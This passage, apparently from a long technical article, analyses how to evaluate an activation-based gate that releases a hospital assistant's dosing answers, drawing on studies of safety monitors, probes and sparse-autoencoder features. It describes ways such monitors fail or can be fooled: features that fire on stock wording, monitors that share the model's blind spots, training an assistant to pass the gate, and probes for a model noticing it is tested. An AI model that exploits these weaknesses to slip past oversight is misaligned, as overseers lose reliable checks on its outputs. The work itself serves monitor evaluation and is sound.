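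The equation also gives the number of cases the hospital needs. If the gate releases m answers and none is wrong, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^m = δ. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%, the engineers need 149 released answers, all correct. Their claim covers 40 drugs, so to show this for each drug separately they need 149 for each drug, or 5,960 in total. Small samples are especially a problem at strict thresholds, where few answers pass. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting error rates when a threshold accepts fewer than 50 answers.

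None of this protects the hospital if its questions change. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set the thresholds of seven safety monitors so that each flagged 1% of a collection of ordinary user messages. On another collection of ordinary messages, the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6%. A threshold set in one hospital's kidney ward could easily be off by as much in another's.

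### The value of a pass

A doctor who sees an answer on the screen knows that the gate passed it. Bayes' rule gives the chance that such an answer is right, and the chance that it is wrong:

P(right | pass) = P(pass | right) · P(right) / P(pass)

P(wrong | pass) = P(pass | wrong) · P(wrong) / P(pass)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(pass):

P(right | pass) / P(wrong | pass) = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong)]

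The odds that an answer is right after a pass are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate of right answers divided by the pass rate of wrong ones. Without the gate, the odds that the hospital's assistant is right are 8,000 to 2,000, or 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58, so the odds after a pass are about 6.3 to 1, which is the 86.4% in the table.

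The hospital's standard of 98% means odds of 49 to 1. To raise the odds from 4 to 1, the gate must pass right answers at 12.25 times the rate it passes wrong ones. If it still passes 95% of right answers, it can pass at most 7.8% of wrong ones, instead of 60%. Passing more right answers hardly helps, because a gate that passed all of them and still passed 60% of wrong ones would reach an accuracy of only 87.0%. Nearly all the possible improvement comes from passing fewer wrong answers, which is why a test that only checks whether the features are active on good answers is so uninformative.

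The value of a pass also depends on how often the assistant is already right about the drug. With the same ratio of 1.58, a pass raises the probability that the assistant's answer is correct to 61% for a drug on which it is right half the time, and to 97% for one on which it is right 95% of the time. The doctor sees the same pass in both cases. The ratio can also change, for instance if developers train the assistant to pass the gate.

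Now suppose the clearance feature tracks only the topic. It is active on 99% of passages about kidneys and 1% of other passages, so its AUROC for the topic could be close to 1. But every question that reaches this gate is about kidneys. The feature is active for 99% of the right answers and 99% of the wrong ones, so the ratio of the two rates is 1. The gate releases 9,900 answers, 80% of which are right, and a more accurate topic detector would not raise that percentage.

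Published monitors can have ratios not far above 1. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested one on a network that finds runways in landing images, a task close to the one Valentin and colleagues monitored. The monitor works much like Cheng and colleagues' older one, but stores ranges of internal values instead of on-off patterns.

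The network got 20.2% of 2,212 test images wrong, so the odds of a right output before a pass were almost the same as the hospital's. Dario and colleagues' figures imply that the monitor passed about 92% of the right outputs and 80% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.14. Accuracy was 81.9% among the outputs it passed, up from 79.8% overall. Adding two more monitors, which check the aircraft's position and the general look of the image, raised this only to 82.3%, and the three together blocked 41% of all images.

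On images with heavy artificial noise, the internal monitor passed about 54% of the right outputs and 94% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 0.57. A pass on those images was therefore evidence that the network had got the runway wrong.

### Long answers and the aggregation rule

Changing how the gate combines its readings over many tokens can change the ratio without any change in the features. Suppose a feature has a 0.1% chance of exceeding its threshold at any given token for no good reason, and the gate uses the maximum over all tokens. If tokens are independent, the chance that this happens at least once in n tokens is

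1 − 0.999ⁿ

The probability of passing by chance is about 5% for a 50-token answer and about 39% for a 500-token answer, so a longer answer is more likely to pass whatever it contains. The formula treats tokens as independent, but neighbouring activations tend to be similar. Chance activations therefore cluster, and somewhat fewer long answers will pass than the formula predicts.

Suppose that all the hospital's answers are 500 tokens long and that each of the 1,200 blocked answers lacks only one of the two features (these figures are also invented). Chance activations would then open the gate for 39% of the blocked answers. The gate would release about 158 more right answers and 315 more wrong ones, and the accuracy of the released answers would fall from 86.4% to 83.7%. The engineers could cut that 39% to 5% by raising the threshold until chance activations were about ten times rarer at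 each token, but the stricter threshold would also block more good answers, especially short ones.

Kramár and colleagues saw a very large effect of this kind. Their probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens raised false alarms on 1.1% of short ordinary prompts and 82% of very long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that takes the mean score missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. The probe they selected averages scores over ten-token windows and takes the highest average. It raised false alarms on 1.2% of the long ordinary prompts and missed 3% of the long attacks.

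*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also considers using only the last token, or a weighted average with learned weights. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) audited probes across 20 domains and found that the last token gave the highest average AUROC of the rules it compared, at 0.95, followed by 0.88 for the maximum and 0.85 for the mean over all tokens. These results come from texts of at most 512 tokens.

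The hospital can avoid most of this problem by checking only the tokens where the assistant writes the dose, since its claim is about activations at that point. If the dose takes five tokens, the chance of an accidental activation is about 0.5%, however long the rest of the answer is.

### Two features that follow the same words

Requiring two features is sometimes much safer than requiring one. Suppose each feature is active for 97% of the right answers and 62% of the wrong ones. Requiring either one alone would give a released accuracy of 86.2%. If the two are independent among right answers and also among wrong ones, their ratios multiply. Both would be active for about 94% of the right answers and 38% of the wrong ones, so requiring both would give a released accuracy of 90.7%.

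But the hospital's gate, which uses both features, passes 60% of the wrong answers and reaches only 86.4%. The second feature adds 0.2 percentage points. This would happen if both features responded to the same stock phrases, such as "reduced clearance may increase the risk of interactions". A wrong answer would then activate both features or neither, depending on whether it contained such a phrase.

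The engineers can check whether the two features are independent by counting the wrong answers for which exactly one of them is active. In the invented figures, this is 4% of the wrong answers, compared with the 47% expected from independent features. Adding a third feature that responds to the same vocabulary would help just as little.

Monitors that flag harmful requests have the same weakness. A gate that requires two features blocks an answer if either is inactive, just as a pair of monitors stops a request if either flags it. Karne found that in 15 of the 21 possible pairs of the seven monitors, both monitors missed the same harmful requests more often than they would if their errors were independent. When Karne held each pair to the false-alarm rate of a single monitor, no pair used this way outperformed the best single monitor.

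### Scoring the cases where the verdict matters

A gate can have a good ratio even when most of the errors it blocks are ones a simple format check would catch. Suppose 1,000 of the assistant's 2,000 wrong answers have no number or have impossible units, and a format check would catch all of them. If the gate blocks 700 of these and only 100 of the other 1,000, where the dose looks plausible, it still blocks 800 wrong answers, so every figure in the table stays the same.

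If the hospital already runs the format check, though, only 8,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones reach the gate. It passes 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.06. Accuracy rises from 88.9% to 89.4%, but the gate blocks 400 right answers along with 100 wrong ones. The engineers should therefore score the gate only on answers that would otherwise reach a doctor.

Karne's main finding is that safety monitors do badly by this standard. Four of the seven monitors were text guards, classifiers that read only the request, and the other three read the model's activations. Karne gave 647 harmful requests to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and recorded which ones it answered. A monitor adds nothing by catching a request that the model would refuse anyway. Yet with thresholds set for 1% false alarms, every monitor caught refused requests more often than answered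 ones, 1.1 to 6.4 times as often across the seven and 2.8 to 3.2 times as often for the three that read activations.

The usual scores didn't show this, because most monitors had an AUROC above 0.85 for telling harmful requests from ordinary ones. Looser thresholds narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Karne's explanation is that the model's internal sign of harm was weak on the requests it answered, so a monitor that relies on this sign misses the same requests as the model.

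A release gate that reads the assistant's activations may share the assistant's mistakes. If the assistant wrongly concludes that a patient's clearance is poor, perhaps because it misread the units, the same error may make the clearance feature strongly active and the dose wrong. The gate's average performance doesn't reveal this, so the engineers have to examine the plausible wrong doses separately.

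The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a more direct approach of running the same scenarios with and without the monitor. To compare the results, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) define three measures in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. Safety gain is the harm the monitor removes, residual hazard is the harm that remains, and availability cost is the useful work the monitor prevents. If every wrong dose counts equally, the hospital's original gate has a safety gain of 8% of all answers, a residual hazard of 12% and an availability cost of 4%.

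Some wrong doses are more harmful than others, so Guerin and colleagues let evaluators give each error its own weight. They also allow for cases where blocking is dangerous, as it could be if a patient urgently needs the drug. They stress that the results hold only for one model in one setting, so the hospital should repeat the test whenever it changes the assistant.

### After a block

The simplest response to a block is to abstain and tell the doctor that the assistant has no answer. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that a system should also name what is missing and then ask for clarification, make one limited check, or hand the task to a person. They tested this approach for AI agents in 144 scenarios with seven model families. Their system blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, and 75% to 92% of authorised scenarios remained usable.

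Telling the doctor what is missing works well for a fact, such as a recent blood test, but less well for a feature, because the doctor may open the gate simply by adding the concept's name to the question.

The hospital might get more out of this gate by using it to choose which answers a pharmacist should check. Of the 1,200 answers it blocks, 800 are wrong, whereas a random 1,200 would contain only 240 wrong ones. A block is therefore much stronger evidence that an answer is wrong than a pass is that an answer is right. If pharmacists correct every blocked answer, 88% of all doses end up right, but the 1,200 wrong answers that passed the gate remain uncorrected.

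*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes rules under which human review counts only if a qualified person can respond before the deadline. If nobody can, the system must wait or stop, and it may never approve the action automatically. In one example, an agent preparing a medication order finds that the patient's medication list is out of date, so it refreshes the list and then asks a clinician to approve the order. Under these rules, a high score on one condition can't offset failure on another, so a very active clearance feature wouldn't make up for an inactive interaction feature.

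A second automatic check can reduce the reviewers' work. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, so that the probe decides the clear cases and a Gemini model decides those in between. Sending about 8% of cases to the Gemini model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the Gemini model alone, though the uncertainty was wide.

The hospital has a good reason to do the same. In its table, 4,500 answers pass at a threshold of 3.0 but not at 5.0, and 3,600 of them (80%) are right, the same accuracy as with no gate. The engineers could release answers above 5.0, send those between 3.0 and 5.0 to a separate dose calculator, and send the rest to a pharmacist. But 7% of the answers above 5.0 are wrong, so the second check should probably cover some of the answers in that group too.

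Letting the assistant retry until it passes is a bad idea. Suppose it keeps making the same mistake but its activations vary independently between attempts. With three attempts at a threshold of 3.0, about 94% of the wrong answers pass at least once, as do nearly all the right ones. The ratio of the two pass rates drops from 1.58 to 1.07, and the accuracy of the released answers drops to 81%. A retry makes sense only if something relevant has changed, such as the list of medicines.

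Changing how blocked answers are handled doesn't help with errors that the gate has no feature for. Zabolotnii tested the strict rule, which requires every condition to hold, on 124 new cases written by another company's model. The rule let through 35 of the 79 faulty cases, and a weighted score tuned in hindsight let through just as many, because neither had a detector for those faults. The hospital's gate has no feature for body weight. If the assistant overlooks that a patient weighs 40 kilograms, both features can still be active, and the gate then passes the overdose straight to the doctor.

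## Testing whether wording alone activates the features

The hospital's gate passes 60% of the assistant's wrong answers, perhaps because its features respond to stock phrases. To find out, the engineers have to separate the concept from its usual wording, although the two nearly always occur together in hospital notes.

### The two-by-two test

They write four sets of 100 short patient notes. In two of the sets the patient's kidney clearance is poor, and in the other two it isn't. Within each pair, one set uses the usual jargon and the other avoids it. All patients within the gate's range have poor clearance, so the engineers deliberately go outside that range to get notes without the concept. After each note the assistant writes a dose, and the engineers check whether the clearance feature reaches its threshold there (all figures are invented):

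| Clearance | Wording | Example | Notes with the feature active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Jargon | "Her renal clearance is 22 ml a minute." | 95 of 100 |
| Poor | Plain | "Her kidneys remove drugs at a fifth of the normal speed." | 30 of 100 |
| Normal | Jargon | "Her renal clearance is 110 ml a minute." | 70 of 100 |
| Normal | Plain | "Her kidneys are working well." | 2 of 100 |

Cue-free recall measures how often the feature activates in passages that contain the concept but not its usual wording. Here it is 30%. Cue-only rejection measures how often the feature stays inactive in passages that contain the usual wording but not the concept. The feature is active in 70 of the 100 notes of this kind, so this is also 30%. Both figures are needed because a feature that never activates has perfect cue-only rejection, and one that always activates has perfect cue-free recall.

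Over all four rows, the feature gives the right reading in 253 of 400 notes, or 63%. A common way to check a feature is to compare only the top and bottom rows, which would make this one look much more accurate, since it gives the right reading in 95 of 100 notes in the top row and 98 of 100 in the bottom row.

In the table, jargon raises the activation rate by 65 percentage points when clearance is poor and by 68 when it is normal. Poor clearance raises the rate by 25 points in notes with jargon and by 28 in notes without it. So the feature responds to the concept, but roughly two and a half times as strongly to the jargon.

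Nearly every file that reaches the gate contains the jargon, so the two jargon rows matter most. The feature is active in 95% of the notes in one row and 70% in the other, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.36. In notes without the jargon, the ratio is 15, which is very good, but the feature is rarely active there.

The notes are the hard part, because if the plain ones are also vaguer or longer, the engineers may be measuring vagueness or length instead. The sets are also fairly small, so a result of 30 active notes out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 40%.

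### A probe that recognised the layout of a test

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) ran almost the same test on probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes to distinguish benchmark questions from people's requests to a chatbot. But benchmark questions, unlike chatbot requests, tend to have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options.

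Devbunova therefore added the two missing combinations. One was chatbot requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and the other was casual dialogue from a test dataset. The table gives the share of each set that the probes classified as a test, based on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

| Text | Usual training | Training on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
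| Test, benchmark layout | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual layout | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real request, benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Real request, casual layout | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the usual training, cue-free recall was 0% and cue-only rejection was 5.5%. The probe had learned to detect a layout. Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training sets, so length doesn't explain this. Formality doesn't either, since rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

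Training on all four combinations largely solved the problem. The improved figures may be too high, though, because all the casual test material came from one collection of dialogues, and the probe trained on other examples from it. The probe could have learned to recognise that collection. Devbunova also studied only one model.

In an early version of the study, faulty control passages made the usual probe look considerably better than it was. Some of the rewritten requests included an answer that the rewriting model had filled in, and the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, it classified about 95% of them as tests.

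### Searching for a genuine reasoning feature

SAE features have the same weakness, and the most thorough evidence concerns reasoning, a concept close to competence. Several research groups have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text and picking the features that differ most between them. But step-by-step solutions are also full of words like "wait", "therefore" and "let's". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such features detect reasoning or these words.

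They require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

- Reasoning specificity: it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- Non-spurious correlation: it stays inactive on text that contains only the phrases typical of reasoning.
- Semantic invariance: its activation stays about the same when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

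Specificity compares the top and bottom rows of the hospital's table. The other two criteria concern the middle rows, which a simple comparison of reasoning with ordinary text leaves out.

#### Why an SAE might prefer the cue

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect trouble. They suppose that the activation h during reasoning has two parts:

h = a·v + b·g

The direction v is a cue that is the same every time, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The other part, g, stands for everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and the next. It is random and spread evenly over n other directions, with an average total energy (the sum of its squared components) of 1, and b sets its size. The SAE then looks for feature strengths z that minimise

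‖h − Wz‖² + λ·(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activation, and the second is the penalty on total strength. The dictionary W contains every direction involved, so without the penalty the SAE could reproduce h perfectly.

With the penalty, the best solution reduces the size of every component by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue keeps a strength of a − λ/2, provided that a is larger than λ/2. The varied part is split over n directions, each with a typical size of only b/√n. When n is large, nearly all of these pieces fall below the cut. The theorem puts a limit on how much of the varied part's energy survives on average:

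surviving energy ≤ b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

Suppose, for illustration, that a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.5. The cue then keeps a strength of 0.75. At most 29% of the varied part's energy survives if it is spread over 25 directions, and at most 1.4% if it is spread over 100. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead of applying a penalty.

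The argument depends on the assumption that the cue is the only stable part of reasoning. If a model had a single direction for "this plan has failed, try another", whatever the wording, the SAE could keep that direction as easily as it keeps "wait". The theorem therefore shows how an SAE can lose a concept that the model represents in a scattered way, but not that the model represents reasoning that way. Ma and colleagues describe the theorem as a simplified model that motivates their experiments.

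#### Inserting a few words

The main experiments used three models, two from Google's Gemma 3 family and a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers took step-by-step reasoning from two datasets, one of difficult mathematics problems and one of general questions, and ordinary text from a large web collection. They cut all of it into 64-token passages and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100 for each combination of model, layer and dataset.

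These candidates separated the two kinds of text fairly well, with an average d between 0.68 and 1.04. But for the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same for both reasoning datasets, which was already a reason to doubt that they all detect reasoning.

Next, Ma and colleagues found the words that activated each candidate feature most strongly and put a few of them into ordinary passages. They usually used three tokens, which they placed at the front, scattered through the text or swapped for other words. They also tried short phrases. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and kept the strongest effect for each feature.

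Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to the inserted tokens with at least a small effect (a d of 0.2 or more), depending on the combination. Between 23% and 66% responded with a large effect (a d of 0.8 or more). The result also varies with the model. In two older Gemma 2 models, about half of the candidates responded, mostly weakly.

A gate depends on how high the readings go, and the evidence on this is a little more mixed. For one layer of the larger Gemma 3 model, the candidates' mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 with inserted words and 558 on real reasoning, so the inserted words closed nearly the whole gap. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the typical reading moved only about a third of the way. The mean was pulled up by a minority of very high readings, which would open a gate. For 70% of the features in this test, the most effective method was to put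 the words at the front, where a hospital form would have its heading.

#### Writing counterexamples

The features that didn't respond to inserted words might have been the genuine ones. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of them from each combination, 248 in all, and asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to refute them. They gave Gemini the passages and tokens that activated each feature, and it proposed an explanation of what the feature detects. It then wrote passages without reasoning that should activate the feature, and rewordings of real reasoning that should not.

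A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature above half the highest level seen on real reasoning. A rewording counted as a counterexample if the activation stayed below 5% of that level. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each kind and usually needed one or two rounds.

None of the 248 features met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. One was active on instructions for packing china and ironing shirts if they contained the word "separately", but inactive on a plain explanation of how to count the minutes from half past ten to noon. Another was active on sentences with phrases such as "First, I need to", but not on the same reasoning written in the third person.

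The zero is striking, but the test is very strict. A capable model that searches for a detector's weak points can probably find three failures of each kind even in a detector that is right on 95% of ordinary text. The test shows that a feature can fail but not how often, which the two-by-two table measures. Some of the counterexamples are also debatable, since working out the order in which to wrap plates and cushion cups is arguably planning, and planning is a kind of reasoning.

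#### Forcing the features to be active

As a supplementary check, Ma and colleagues steered the larger Gemma 3 model. They took its top three candidates at one layer and, for one feature at a time, added twice the feature's highest observed activation while the model answered difficult questions:

| Feature | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
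| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

None of the features improved the answers, and two made them much worse. This is weak evidence either way. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so the drop from 26.7% to 20.0% is a difference of two answers. The science questions have four options each, so a score of 13.6% is worse than guessing, and the steering may just have damaged the model's output. Ma and colleagues don't treat steering performance as a reliable sign of what a feature represents. Whether the model uses a feature causally is a separate question that needs a more careful intervention.

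#### How far the result reaches

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features that researchers select by comparing two kinds of text. Their results don't rule out a feature that responds partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, just as the hospital's clearance feature responds partly to a cue and partly to its concept. A model might also spread its representation of reasoning over many features, or store it in a form that no single direction captures.

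Given these limits, the hospital's approach may still work. Its engineers plan to use a small combination of features for each concept, and "this patient's clearance is poor" is far narrower than reasoning in general, so the model may well have a stable direction for it. But they can't infer this just because the feature separates kidney notes from other notes. The candidate features in this study also passed that kind of comparison, then failed later tests.

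### SAEs trained on whole passages

The strongest reply is that the usual way of training SAEs is at fault. An ordinary SAE is trained to reproduce the activation at every token, which strongly encourages it to record which word is there. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) trained SAEs on longer stretches of text instead.

They cut documents into passages of 32 to 512 tokens and averaged the activations of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, over each passage. A single "wait" has a weight of less than 1% in an average over 128 tokens. Their Mean-Chunk SAE learns to reproduce this average. A second version, Cross-Chunk, learns to predict the average of the neighbouring passage without seeing that passage. Knowing the subject of one passage helps with this prediction, while knowing its exact words helps little. A third version, Joint-Chunk, does both tasks.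 For comparison, they trained two token-level SAEs, BatchTopK and Temporal, on the same text with dictionaries of the same size. Temporal is also trained to give neighbouring tokens similar features.

To test for reasoning, the researchers chose five relations: explaining a cause, planning, backtracking, following an assumption through and extending a pattern. A language model wrote 500 passages for each relation. The researchers used 400 of each 500 to choose one feature for that relation and kept the other 100 for testing. They set each feature's threshold so that the feature was active on at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents, then fixed both.

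The language model rewrote each of the 100 test passages in two ways. The cue-free version kept the relation and broad topic but dropped the familiar words, as in a story about someone who finds a road closed and takes another. The cue-only version kept the words and the setting but removed the relation, as when someone asks a visitor to wait at the door. A separate review rejected failed rewrites before anyone measured the features.

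Mean-Chunk detected 66% of the cue-free passages about backtracking, while both token-level SAEs detected under 5%. Mean-Chunk also largely stayed inactive on the cue-only passages. For the five relations together, Wang, Yang and colleagues average cue-free recall and cue-only rejection into one score:

| SAE | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|
| Temporal (token-level) | 25.9% |
| BatchTopK (token-level) | 46.6% |
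| Joint-Chunk, three settings | 59.2% to 64.0% |

Both token-level SAEs scored below 50%, which is what a feature that is never active would score. To get its score, Temporal's features must have been active on at least 48% of the cue-only passages. Temporal was also the best of all the SAEs at detecting the original passages, where the words and the relation occur together, so testing only on those passages would have led to choosing the SAE that did worst on this score.

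This is good evidence that passage-level features can recognise at least one kind of reasoning without its usual words. It also weakens any general reading of Ma and colleagues' result. But the comparison favours the new SAEs, because the cue-free passages leave out the words that most strongly activated the token-level SAEs, and the cue-only passages deliberately include them. No controls target the weaknesses of Mean-Chunk, which could rely on surface cues of its own, such as the tone or rhythm of a paragraph. Wang, Yang and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that people searching for examples of reasoning will also want the ones without obvious words. That is reasonable for a search tool, but if the passage-level features are to be used in a gate, somebody should also run the counterexample search on them.

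Part of the difference comes from how the features are read. The token-level scores used the highest activation anywhere in a document, so one word was enough to pass the threshold. When Wang, Yang and colleagues averaged BatchTopK's features over 128-token passages and reset the threshold, its cue-only rejection on backtracking rose by 24 percentage points, but its recall on the original passages fell by 31 points.

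The hospital can't apply passage-level features to the dose alone, because a dose takes about five tokens and these SAEs need at least 32. The engineers would have to apply them to the paragraph in which the assistant explains the dose. The features would depend less on single words, but the engineers would be less sure that the concept was active when the assistant chose the number.

### Probes for harmful requests and required capabilities

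A supervised probe has no sparsity penalty, so Ma and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it, but it can still learn the wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found this in probes that detect malicious requests, which they trained on several open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same datasets, but the accuracy of a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases was also above 95% in most cases.

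They then had GPT-4o make the malicious requests harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests to remove the typical phrasing as well, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly, so they had evidently relied mostly on the phrasing. Single words also affected the results. On a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), the probes raised false alarms on 40% to 80%.

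The probes also missed most harmful requests with unfamiliar phrasing, catching between 0% and 43% of those in two malicious datasets they hadn't been trained on. When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked three of the models whether requests were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. So the models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the probes had learned an easier distinction.

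Better training examples make probes less sensitive to wording alone, but don't fully solve the problem. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on a collection whose harmless requests deliberately contain the same alarming words as the harmful ones. On requests of held-out types, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than a text-only classifier's. On requests from other collections, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sound harmful.

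*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to the hospital's problem because its probes are trained to predict what a task requires. Before a model starts its answer, they predict whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it asks for a change in the world, such as a booking. A prediction counts as right only if all three parts are right.

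On ordinary requests, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B were right 94% of the time. Choo and colleagues then tried 220 requests with misleading wording. One states that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the model needs to look up live stock data, but the answer is already in the request.

| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading wording |
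|---|---|---|
| Probes on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Words and letter sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Separate text-embedding model | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The fall from 94% to 60% means that the probes rely considerably on wording. But they still beat the best text-only classifier by almost 22 percentage points, so they also detect something that these classifiers miss. Results for three other models were similar, at 58% to 62%. Accuracy varied widely across the three parts. When requests had misleading cues about whether they ask for a change in the world, the probes classified that part correctly 97% of the time. When the misleading cues were about the need for processing, accuracy was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. A gate that needs several concepts should therefore test each one separately.

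These probes detect only what a request needs. Choo and colleagues didn't test whether the models use this information when they act.

### When a cue is good enough

One could object that the gate is useful whatever the feature represents, as long as the right wording and competence usually go together. A medical student who uses the right terms usually knows more than one who doesn't, and examiners reasonably take this into account. Similarly, the assistant may get the dose right more often when it writes about reduced clearance.

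The objection is partly right, as the hospital's own feature shows. Suppose that half of the notes on one ward describe a patient with poor clearance. Doctors there seldom mention clearance unless it is a problem, so 90% of those notes use the jargon and only 5% of the others do. At the activation rates from the two-by-two test, the feature would be active in about 470 of every 1,000 notes, and the patient would have poor clearance in 94% of them (all these figures are invented). The feature would therefore be a usable detector of poor clearance on that ward, even though it mostly responds to wording.

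Then the ward installs software that prints a line headed "Renal clearance" in every note. The feature and its four activation rates stay the same. But the feature is now active in 825 of every 1,000 notes, and only 58% of those describe a patient with poor clearance, compared with 50% of all notes. The ward's staff might not notice anything wrong, because the most visible change is that the gate opens more often.

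Cues therefore stop being acceptable evidence of competence when something else produces the words. They can come from a template, from a doctor who has learned which phrases get an answer through, or from a guideline that the assistant copies out before choosing a dose. Training that rewards the assistant for passing the gate could also produce them. In each case many readings go wrong at once and in the same direction, which is worse than the same number of scattered errors. The change doesn't have to be visible in ordinary language either. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that small optimised changes to an input can alter SAE concept readings while barely affecting the model's own activations.

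If the words alone are enough to decide which answers to release, the hospital doesn't need to read activations, because a text search for "renal clearance" is cheaper and any doctor can understand it. The engineers should run that search on the same 10,000 marked answers, along with a simple classifier trained on the text. If either reaches the gate's 86.4% accuracy on released answers while releasing as many, the features add nothing.

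If the engineers want a feature that tracks the concept itself, they can choose a new combination using notes from all four sets, much as Devbunova did with the probe. They should draw the list of words to avoid partly from the tokens that activate the feature most strongly, because a doctor may not guess which words matter. The final test then needs new notes by different writers, because the new combination may reflect the habits of whoever wrote the plain notes.

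## Testing whether the answer depends on the active concept

If the engineers find a new combination of features that is active whenever a note describes poor clearance, however the doctor words it, the assistant very probably represents the concept. But it may still write the standard adult dose, because the parts of the network that choose the dose may not use this information.

### Why a model can represent a concept without using it

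Each layer multiplies activations by its weights, and some directions have no effect on the result. In the invented model, the clearance direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0). Suppose the layer that sets the dose uses only the direction (0.8, 0, −0.6, 0). Moving an activation along the clearance direction then changes the dose signal by 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 per unit. The dose would stay the same even if the clearance reading rose from 3.6 to 10. The model may carry the clearance information for another purpose, such as writing a later sentence about the kidneys.

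Probes can read information from a network that the network doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models of nested brackets. Probes could read depth, distance and the identity of the most recently opened bracket from the activations, but the models used only the bracket's identity. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the image patches that showed the objects changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those patches, but replacing their activations no longer changed the answer. So the layer where probes work best may come too late to affect the answer.

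The example most relevant to the hospital comes from medical triage, which sorts patients by urgency. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 400 cases. Of these, 144 involved a hazard, such as a drug interaction or a drug that is unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. A probe on the model's activations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.98, but the model's replies flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). A gate that required an active hazard concept would probably have released many of the replies that missed the hazard.

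These figures may somewhat overstate the gap. A doctor wrote 132 of the hazard cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that detected only a case's source would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Basu and colleagues also used a keyword list to decide whether a reply had flagged a hazard, so a reply that expressed urgency in other words counted as a miss.

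### Concepts that become active on request

An instruction can make a concept active even when the task has nothing to do with that concept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured the cosine similarity between the activations and a direction for the word. Cosine similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

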